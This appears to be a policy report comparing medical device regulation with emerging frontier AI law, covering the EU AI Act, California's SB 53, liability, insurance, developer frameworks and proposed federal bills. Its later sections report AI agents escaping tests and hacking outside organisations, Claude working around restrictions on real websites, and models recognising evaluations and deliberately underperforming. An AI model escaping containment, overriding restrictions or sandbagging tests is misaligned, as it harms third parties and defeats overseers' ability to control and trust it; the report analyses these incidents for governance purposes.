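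The two cases differ in whether anyone could profit from making the product safer. A scanner maker could charge more for a machine with a lower dose, while DuPont could do little about how Vitek used its Teflon. In *Managing Medical Device Liability Through Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2023) advise device companies to consider liability when they first design a product, and to separate features that customers will pay for from features that protect against lawsuits. Liability probably matters most to engineers for the second kind, since companies can already profit from the first.

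Lawsuits against device makers seem to slow product releases more than they slow the research behind them. Galasso and Luo (2026), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed leading device companies and found that both defendants and their rivals introduced fewer new products in categories where there had been a lawsuit, but neither group filed fewer patents. The lawsuits may not be the cause, because people sue over products that hurt them, and news of a hazard could lead companies to hold back similar products even without a lawsuit.

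### The delay for the first maker

A company that invents a new type of device may have to apply for approval before anyone has decided what evidence the application should contain. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, measured the resulting burden using data on 847 high-risk devices of 249 types, from applications made between 1977 and 2007.

The first device of its type spent 7.2 months (about 34 per cent) longer under review than the first follow-on device. Later entrants had no such delay. Stern estimated that tying up money for this long costs the first entrant at least $6.7 million, about 7 per cent of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. For new drugs, later entrants had slightly longer reviews than first entrants.

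The delay for first devices seemed to come from uncertainty about what an application should contain. Stern found little support for the explanation that reviewers need time to understand a new technology. The FDA sometimes creates a new category for a device that works in a familiar way, such as a heart defibrillator with a second electrode. The first device in such a category still took longer, even though reviewers already understood the technology.

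Stern found that formal FDA guidance on nine device types shortened approval times for later applicants by about 40 per cent, or 6.1 months, as Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation* reports. This helps separate the effect of published standards from that of requiring approval. The companies needed approval both before and after the guidance, but afterwards their engineers knew which tests to run.

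Nine types is a small sample, and the FDA chose when to publish guidance. It probably did so once its reviewers had worked out what evidence they wanted, and reviews might have become faster then anyway. Stern also had data only on devices that the FDA eventually approved, and measured the speed of approval, not their safety.

Delay also affects which firms innovate. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the published version of Stern's study, found that small firms were less likely to be the first to enter a new device market. A small firm has more trouble paying for the wait, and its rivals benefit from the questions it settles with the regulator. This is consistent with Rogers's finding that inexperienced firms responded most to lighter rules.

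### What nobody has tested

All of these studies measure changes to the rules for products or industries that already existed. None compares new technologies whose legal rules were settled before deployment with similar ones whose rules were settled afterwards, and nobody has assigned that order at random. The pioneer products in Stern's study come closest to being new technologies, but the FDA already had jurisdiction over all of them and required approval for each, so only the details of the standard were missing.

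Removing a rule also does not necessarily undo the effects of introducing it. When the FDA stopped reviewing ventilator tubing before sale, the makers still had the designs, test methods and trained staff they had developed under review. A company that had never faced review might have had none of these. So even if lighter approval did not make mature devices less safe, we cannot conclude that they would have become equally safe without early review.

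A direct test would be to choose at random which new technologies, out of a large number, get their rules before launch, then compare the first designs. No government is likely to do that with jurisdiction or liability, but a smaller version seems feasible. The FDA cannot write guidance for every new type of device at once, so it could choose at random which types get it first, then compare what engineers test and build.

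## Frontier AI: who has authority now and how developers have responded

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by a widely quoted estimate it had 100 million users about two months later. By the measure applied to Facebook, large-scale deployment of frontier AI therefore dates from early 2023. Neither the United States nor the European Union then had a law written for such models. EU duties for developers began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026. More than a billion people were using the technology before governments had settled most of the law on it. (China acted sooner, with rules for public chatbots from August 2023.)

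Existing laws applied to frontier AI from the start. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks, until it had added an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. By enforcing a general privacy law, the regulator changed the product, but the changes did not make the model itself safer.

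### Who regulates, and by what standard

| | European Union | California | New York | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who regulates | The European Commission's AI Office | Attorney general; the emergency services office receives reports | A new office in the state's financial regulator, and the attorney general | No dedicated regulator |
| What standard | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Much the same, from January 2027 | No statute on frontier safety |
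| Who pays for harm | National law, with strict liability for defective software from 9 December 2026 | General accident law | General accident law | Leaves it mainly to the states |
| Permission before release | None | None, but the developer must publish a report | None | None |

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021 without a chapter on general-purpose models, and legislators added one during negotiations before the Act became law in 2024. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, biological incidents, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that a model belongs in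 this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

Most large developers chose to show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. A signatory writes a safety framework, assesses each model under it and sends the AI Office a report, but does not have to wait for approval before releasing the model. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026).

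For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The Commission says it will try "technical compliance dialogues" first.

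The AI Office may not have enough people to do much else. It had 145 staff in July, 38 of them on its safety team, Soares reports. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The Atomic Energy Commission had trouble in the 1960s when applications grew much faster than its staff, which suggests that staffing could matter as much as the wording of the Act.

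California's law, SB 53, is the narrower successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. Legislative staff called its approach "very light-touch" in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. It must also publish a report when it releases a model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

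The EU's maximum fine is far larger than California's maximum for one violation. For a company with annual revenue of 20 billion, the EU maximum is 600 million, or about 11 days' revenue, and the Californian maximum is about 26 minutes' revenue.

Under SB 53, a company writes the standard it has to meet. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends this as a way to collect evidence when regulators know too little to write good rules, which is close to Owens's argument about cars. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) questioned how compliance would be verified, predicting that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

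New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*). Amendments brought it close to California's law, but it differs in its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its dedicated office. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. In July 2026, Illinois began requiring an independent third party to audit a developer's safety practices, which no other state requires, according to Dunne (2026).

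The federal government has mostly tried to stop states from regulating AI, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In an executive order signed on 11 December 2025, President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept burdensome ones. An executive order cannot by itself preempt a state statute, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump's order.

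As in the earlier retrofit example, the order could affect engineering if it makes companies think a future requirement is less likely, even if no court ever strikes down a state law.

### Who pays, and who will insure

The EU has gone furthest on liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software, whose status was uncertain under the 1985 version. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects. Courts can order them to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

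Suppose a German patient follows a chatbot's advice about a dose and ends up in hospital. She would have to show that the chatbot was defective and that it caused her injury, but a judge could make the developer hand over its test results. This gives developers a reason to have good test results and to be careful about what they write down. The directive covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of personal data. It does not cover purely financial losses, and businesses cannot claim under it.

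The Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over negligence. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement on it. Negligence claims therefore still fall under 27 national legal systems.

American developers face general accident law, as carmakers do. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators dropped liability provisions to get SB 53 passed. Courts have barely tested whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot itself generates.

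Some insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusion. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions of generative AI for general liability policies.

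The insurers worry most that many customers could suffer the same failure at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses each have a 1 per cent chance a year of an AI failure costing 100,000. If the failures are independent, an insurer pays about 100 claims a year, or 10 million, and can set a premium with some confidence. If all 10,000 businesses use the same model and one flaw causes every failure, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and 1 billion in the other. The expected cost is the same in both cases, but a 1 billion payout could bankrupt the insurer.

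Nuclear insurers, who faced a similar problem in the 1950s, limited their cover and inspected the plants. Specialist insurers now test some AI products before covering them, but when an insurer excludes AI from a policy, it doesn't inspect the AI either. Most of these exclusions apply to businesses that use AI, so they affect developers only if those businesses demand promises of compensation or better evidence of safety.

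### What developers changed, and why

Developers' clearest changes to products or tests came after lawsuits, incidents or their own findings. The changes they made after a date set by law were mostly to documents.

| Change | Date | What prompted it | What it altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | September 2025 | A suit over a teenager's death, and pressure from officials | The system |
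| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | November 2025 | Suits, regulators' questions and a new Californian law | The system |
| Anthropic publishes a compliance framework | December 2025 | SB 53 | Mostly paperwork |
| Microsoft reviews its framework half as often | February 2026 | "Regulatory obligations" | Paperwork |
| Anthropic drops its commitment to pause and adds risk reports | February 2026 | Competition | Paperwork at first, possibly later releases |
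| Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The model's hacking ability | Who could use the system |
| OpenAI publishes a governance framework | May 2026 | SB 53 and the EU Code | Mostly paperwork |
| Anthropic suspends live internet access in internal evaluations | October 2026 | Unintended actions on real websites | The testing |

Many developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, which allows a rough comparison of frameworks from before and after the law. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced individual commitments through 12 revisions by seven developers. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

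That figure may make the trend look worse than it is, since developers also added 173 commitments. If every addition counts as an improvement, weakenings make up only 48 per cent of the changes. The figure also gives dropping a promise to pause development the same weight as dropping one item from a list of tests.

SB 53 made little visible difference when it took effect. The share of changes that weakened a document was 78 per cent in revisions completed before that date and 72 per cent in later ones, a gap that could easily be chance. Developers also did not become more open about what they had changed. Their own accounts failed to clearly identify 60 per cent of the changes made before 2026 and 67 per cent of those made afterwards. SB 53 requires a large developer to justify a material change, but a company can explain why it revised a document without listing what it revised.

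Zhu does not claim that the law caused either difference, and only eight of the revisions came with an account that could be checked. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, and no second person coded the changes independently. Anthropic's own policy was among the documents, but the share classed as weakening is still 67 per cent without it.

In one case the law seems to have lowered a standard. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how to improve its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the minimum frequency for reviews in the EU Code, and wrote in its change log that it was aligning with regulatory obligations. Kolstad and colleagues expected the threat of liability to keep firms somewhat above a legal minimum, but nobody is likely to sue Microsoft over how often it holds these discussions.

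xAI's revision of June 2026 was less trivial. Its earlier framework set a numerical limit for releasing a model, which was that it should be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The new text refers instead to "systemic risk acceptance criteria", a term from the EU Code. The old limit was a lenient one, but an outsider could have checked it. Zhu found no public explanation of the revision.

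### One framework for the law and another for the company

Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one framework for legal compliance and another that they set for themselves. Anthropic said that much of its compliance framework continued practices it had followed for years, and that its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet baseline legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework covers practices that go beyond those requirements.

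This is a sensible response to SB 53. A company that can be penalized for breaking its own framework has a reason to include only what it is sure it will do and put its more ambitious commitments elsewhere, so the more demanding promises are probably the hardest to enforce.

The developers' legal documents cover some hazards that their voluntary policies dropped. OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its May 2026 legal document covers harmful manipulation, which the EU Code lists. Anthropic removed references to cyber operations from its voluntary policy in February 2026, but its compliance framework still covers cyberattacks. The added coverage is more than a formality, but OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on testing before it.

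The biggest change to a voluntary policy had little to do with the law. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy implied that it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the company dropped this implied commitment because it thought a pause would only let less careful rivals take the lead. Anthropic also turned its strictest future security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, into a recommendation for the whole industry.

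Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund note that the reports overlap with what California and the EU Code expect, so the law may be part of the reason for them. They were at first unhappy that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, but came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would probably not have kept. A footnote in the old policy had already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if rivals did not match them.

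Anthropic's other reason was that the old policy discouraged it from declaring a model dangerous, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Figueroa and colleagues modelled a similar disincentive, but in this case the company had written the penalty itself. This is a reason to expect trouble from any rule that attaches heavy consequences to a developer's own test results, unless somebody else can run the tests too.

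Reports on individual models are harder to compare. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before its model card, and xAI released Grok 4 without one. SB 53 now requires a report by the time of release. In September 2026, however, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the allegation is right, a legal duty did not prevent a lapse much like the earlier ones. The allegation also came from an outside group, as critics of the law had predicted.

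### When models broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026, an AI agent running on two OpenAI models got out of a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Days later, Anthropic said that its models had hacked three other organisations during testing, as Fortune (2026) reported.

SB 53 had been in force for more than six months but did not cover the OpenAI hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law defines losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, because legislators had disasters in mind and left out near misses. Aviation and nuclear regulators collect reports of near misses because they are far more common than disasters and often have the same causes. For example, valves had stuck in earlier incidents before a stuck valve contributed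 to the accident at Three Mile Island.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The EU's new product liability rules would not have helped Hugging Face, since they do not compensate businesses.

Officials then moved fairly quickly. By late August the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory move under the Act (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). California's attorney general opened a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen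 it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have wanted its rivals to bear the same costs that it now expected to bear. Even then, a common rule would be useful because it would keep careful developers from being at a competitive disadvantage.

Anthropic made the clearest change in testing. On 9 October it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. It suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. No law specifically required this, though regulators were by then questioning the whole industry.

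The suspension makes the tests safer but less realistic. A model that will browse the internet for customers must now be tested on a simulated internet, where it may behave differently. Carmakers avoid part of this problem by moving from a test track to public roads with a trained driver, but a person can't supervise thousands of agents in the same way.

In April 2026, before any incident, Anthropic also limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their systems before others had similar tools. The restriction excluded many customers who would have paid, and it left Anthropic to decide who got access. IAPP reports that the European Commission was still pressing for access that spring, and that a spokesman said its powers from August would secure access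 if needed. Until August, European officials could request access but not require it, though Anthropic did offer it to the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Agence Europe. Early legal authority would have mattered here even without a standard, because a regulator could have examined the model instead of relying on Anthropic's description.

### Lawsuits over children

In October 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. In the first months after the suit, the company added a separate model for teenagers and reminders about time spent on the app. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The company announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, and did so the next month.

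That removed a central feature for a whole group of users, so it was a substantial change to the product rather than paperwork. It is less clear which authority prompted it, because by then the company faced several suits, the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from it, 44 attorneys general had warned the industry about harm to children, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots.

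The timing is clearer for OpenAI. On 26 August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued the company over his death. The same day, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It announced parental controls within a week and launched them at the end of September. Parents can set quiet hours, switch off some features and receive a warning if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages and applying stricter settings to those it took to be minors.

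Hazard analysis should find faults like the weakness in long conversations. A distressed teenager may talk to a chatbot for hours, so testing mainly short exchanges doesn't match how the chatbot is used. McDermid and colleagues' complaint that developers pay too little attention to context of use fits this case well. SB 53 would not have required developers to test long conversations, because the law concerns catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage.

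The controls have not ended the litigation. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other attorneys general sued in October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October, and 42 attorneys general objected to a sale of its users' conversations. A bankrupt company may be unable to compensate everyone it has harmed, which is the first weakness Shavell identified in relying on liability.

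These suits changed products faster than any of the frontier statutes, but only after children had died. They also dealt with harms that a family can trace to one company's chatbot. If a model helped someone release a virus, the victims might never learn which model it was.

### What a frontier safety case would contain

None of these laws requires a full safety case like the one a regulator reads before approving a nuclear plant. OpenAI's framework comes closest to such a case, since the company says it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion.

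Suppose a developer wants to show that a new model can safely work as a programming agent with internet access. The top claim might be that it will not seriously damage anybody else's computer systems. The developer would list the ways this could happen, such as the agent stealing a password to finish a task, and then support the claim with some combination of three arguments:

| Argument | Evidence | How it could fail |
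|---|---|---|
| The model is unable to do the damage | Skilled testers try to make it break into realistic networks, and it cannot | The testers miss an ability, or users give the model better tools |
| Other safeguards would stop it | Testers tell the model to escape, and the barriers and monitors catch it | The model finds a route that the testers did not try |
| The model would not try | It behaves well across many tests, and researchers find no sign of hidden aims | It behaves differently when it is not being tested |

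The case would also name the events that make it out of date, such as retraining or access to new tools.

Safety cases for frontier models typically argue that the model is unable to cause serious harm, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). That is the simplest argument to test, and it worked reasonably well for weak models. After the break-ins of July 2026, developers of the strongest models can hardly argue that theirs are unable to hack. They have to depend more on safeguards and on the model's behaviour, where the methods are much less mature.

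Rare behaviour is difficult to rule out by testing. If an agent attempts something dangerous in one task out of a million and customers give it 10 million tasks a day, it will make about ten such attempts a day. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million tests without an attempt. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and an AI model, unlike a syringe pump, may be able to detect that it is being tested. In OpenAI's framework, even the lowest tier for loss of control includes models that can recognise an evaluation if prompted, and may deliberately do slightly worse when instructed to.

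Safeguards can also fail together from a single cause, as at Browns Ferry. If a developer has one copy of a model check another's work, both copies may overlook the same trick.

There is also no agreement on what level of risk is acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frontier frameworks typically lack the numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, and that there are no standardised external audits. Illinois will now require audits anyway, so auditors there will have to judge whether a company followed its own framework before anyone has settled what evidence a good framework should require.

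## Proposals for settling authority over frontier AI, tested against the cases

Congress can no longer settle legal authority over chatbots before people use them widely, but it could still do so for unreleased models. As of early December 2026, members had published three detailed proposals for a federal regulator of frontier AI, and Senate leaders were negotiating a fourth. None had become law, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027.

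### What the bills would do

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes its strictest duties apply.

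A developer's duties grow with its size, measured over three years:

| Developer | Added duties |
|---|---|
| Any that trains a covered model | Publish a report by the time it releases a model; report critical safety incidents |
| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums; pay for a yearly compliance audit |
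| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Retain a licensed private evaluator to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

Safeguards are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits of $50 billion a year but has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, so its safeguards could count as adequate. A nuclear regulator would be very unlikely to license a reactor on those odds.

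Under the bill, a developer would not need permission to release a model, but the Commerce Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use if a catastrophe were imminent. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable on a fresh finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, about 18 per cent of daily revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The bill would also bar every other federal official from restricting a model on these grounds.

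The July bill would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Trahan's November revision makes the federal rules a minimum instead. It keeps the independent evaluators and allows corrective orders, but Obernolte has not formally joined it.

The SAFE AI Act goes further. In an outline released on 19 November, its three sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, promised civil penalties, emergency powers and "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a later discussion draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. It would also let CAISI, the government's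 testing centre, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect write the Trump administration's current approach into law. If so, some releases already depend on officials' approval, even though no statute requires it. The White House has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

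The fourth proposal comes from Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. In September they were considering a duty of care that would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report based partly on information from Senate aides. The negotiators had not published a text.

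| Proposal | Who regulates | What standard | Who pays for harm | Permission before use | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July | Commerce Department, with private evaluators | Federal minimums for frameworks; benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | General accident law | None, but emergency orders | Displaces state frontier safety duties |
| FRONTIER Act, November | The same | No binding federal safety standard | No special rule reported | None, but officials can block dangerous models | States may go further |
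| SAFE AI Act, draft | Commerce Department, with its own evaluators | Set by the government | Developer, for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Testing first; the Secretary can block release | States may go further |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department, with private evaluators | Conditions for a licence | No special rule reported | Yes | States may go further |
| Senate draft, September | Under negotiation | Duty of care against catastrophic risks | Depends on who may enforce the duty | Officials could block certain models, subject to a court challenge | Overrides state AI laws |

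The Senate draft's entry on payment matters because, if victims could sue over a breach of the duty, developers would face the uncertainty about future verdicts that Kolstad and colleagues modelled. If only the government could enforce the duty, it would work more like a loosely worded regulation.

### Permission before release may come too late

The break-ins of July 2026 happened while developers were testing their models, so a licence that applied only at public release would not have prevented them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would at least improve on California's reporting rule, because it lists loss of control as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one of the act's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was trying in August to add language on containing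 models.

Drone and car regulators can usually wait until a product goes outside, but nuclear regulators have to act earlier, so a utility needs one permission to build a reactor and another to load the fuel. For an AI model, the equivalent of loading the fuel is probably when its developer first gives it tools and a network connection, even for a test. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating that step because it covers internal use, but its evaluators would still have to test the model somewhere. Developers also run many unfinished versions of a model, and requiring a permit for each would be unworkable. It would be more practical for a regulator to approve the test environment once and inspect it regularly.

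### Registers and responsible companies

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that governments should build legal infrastructure as well as write rules. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, she proposes registers for frontier models, registration and identification for AI agents, and markets in regulatory services.

Officials could use a register of models to find out who is responsible for each one, much as Britain will require a named company to answer for how an automated car drives. That company knows it is responsible for driving, but a general-purpose model may be built into thousands of other firms' products. Suppose an accounting firm connects a model to its clients' bank accounts, and the model makes a transfer nobody asked for. The developer, the firm that sold the accounting software and the accountants all contributed to that transfer.

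The SAFE AI Act would make the developer liable for unintended actions against third parties. The developer would clearly be liable for the July break-ins, since nobody had asked the models to attack Hugging Face. Liability is less clear in the accountants' case if their instructions were careless, and even less clear if somebody had downloaded and retrained the model.

The nearest precedent for agents is Remote ID for drones. Somebody who ignores the drone rules usually has one drone, whereas somebody with a downloaded model could run thousands of unregistered agents. But unregistered agents are easier to exclude, because a bank can refuse to deal with an agent that cannot identify its owner, while a pilot cannot refuse to share airspace with an unregistered drone.

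### Who should hire the inspector?

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposes that the government decide what outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would compete to find better methods. This could help with the staff shortages that affected the Atomic Energy Commission and now affect the EU's AI Office, because private regulators can pay more and hire faster.

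The evaluators in the FRONTIER Act follow a similar plan and have a similar conflict of interest. Suppose an evaluator earns $20 million a year from each of five developers. If it fails a doubtful model, it may lose that client. If it passes the model and the mistake is discovered, it loses its licence and all $100 million a year. On those figures, it does better financially by passing the model unless the chance of discovery is above 20 per cent.

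The bill tries to raise that chance. The Under Secretary must revoke an evaluator's licence if a model it approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. Evaluators must also show that they are independent of the AI industry. Still, the utilities did not choose the outside experts who reviewed American reactors. Having officials rather than developers choose each evaluator would remove much of the conflict of interest while keeping private expertise.

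*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing dedicated examiners inside companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Resident examiners see more than an annual auditor, but only if they understand what they are looking at. Schwartzstein and Shleifer's argument about expertise applies here, since an examiner who has to ask the developer what a test means adds little.

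### Scaling permission to risk

The same framework proposes AI hazard levels, modelled on the categories federal agencies use for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Each level would require its own safeguards, and agencies would publish the levels within six months. Engineers would benefit from knowing the requirements before designing the system, as European drone operators do.

But the European method scores a particular flight, partly by how many people live under the route, and a general-purpose model has no equivalent of a route. Its hazard level would have to depend mainly on its capabilities and tools, so a developer could avoid a higher level by testing badly. Anthropic gave a similar incentive as one reason for changing its own policy. Somebody other than the developer therefore needs to run the tests that decide the level.

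Frequent updates are another difficulty, and the FDA's predetermined change plans offer a partial solution. A stroke detector's plan needs only a minimum performance level, since finding more strokes is almost always better. A frontier model can become more dangerous as it improves, so its plan also needs a maximum for dangerous capabilities. If officials approve a model that completes 10 per cent of a set of realistic hacking tasks, the plan could allow updates without further review as long as they stay below 15 per cent and pass the same containment tests. The limit has to be set relative to the approved version, because a limit of five points above the previous version would allow the score to pass 50 per cent after nine updates.

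No plan of this kind works once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone can then copy and run the model. The FRONTIER Act treats releasing the weights as a possible substantial modification, which would require a new assessment. That is the right time to assess the model, because an emergency order could not recall the copies. By contrast, Waymo can correct its whole fleet overnight, and even AECL could find all 11 Therac-25s.

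### Strict liability and punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would rely more on courts. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes strict liability for harm from advanced AI, mandatory insurance, and punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal a risk of harm too large for anyone to compensate.

Suppose a flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which no developer could pay for. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The same flaw has a 1 in 10 chance each year of causing a minor accident that costs $10 million. Under ordinary strict liability, the developer would expect to pay $1 million a year for the minor accident and very little for the disaster. To make the developer face the full risk, a court would have to add $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the minor accident happened.

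This is an ingenious answer to the problem that a bankrupt company cannot pay after a catastrophe. But the punitive award in the example is 1,000 times the compensation. In the Key Largo case, three states objected to a ratio of less than five, and the Supreme Court has said that few awards above nine times compensation will satisfy the Constitution. A statute might help, though the jury would still have to estimate the 1-in-1,000 figure.

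A developer with $5 billion could not pay the $10 billion either, so Weil adds insurance. An insurer could inspect the model before release and charge more for a dangerous one. But some insurers are already trying to exclude AI from ordinary policies.

A shared fund like the nuclear pool could cover more. If six developers had to match the roughly $16 billion available after a nuclear accident, each would promise about $2.6 billion beyond the first $500 million. Each would pay about a sixth of the damage between $500 million and $16 billion, compared with one ninety-fifth for the owner of a single reactor in the nuclear pool. A pool with fewer members would therefore give a careless developer more reason to improve, and its rivals more reason to watch it.

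The analogy fails for the largest harms. A $1 trillion disaster would be about 60 times the size of the fund. Radiation comes from a known plant, but investigators might never find out which model helped design a virus. A foreign developer, or a criminal using downloaded weights, would pay nothing into the pool.

Strict liability could also lead developers to stop giving models away. A company that publishes its model's weights for free has little to earn and a great deal to lose in court, much as DuPont did when it supplied implant makers. If it stopped, researchers and small firms would lose access, but whether the change would be harmful overall depends on how dangerous the model is.

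### Legal protection in return for meeting a standard

Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would let developers choose to be certified by a private body that the government oversees. In return, they could not be sued over customers' misuse of their models. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in 2025, would protect developers in some cases where professionals such as doctors use AI, if the developers publish certain documents about the model.

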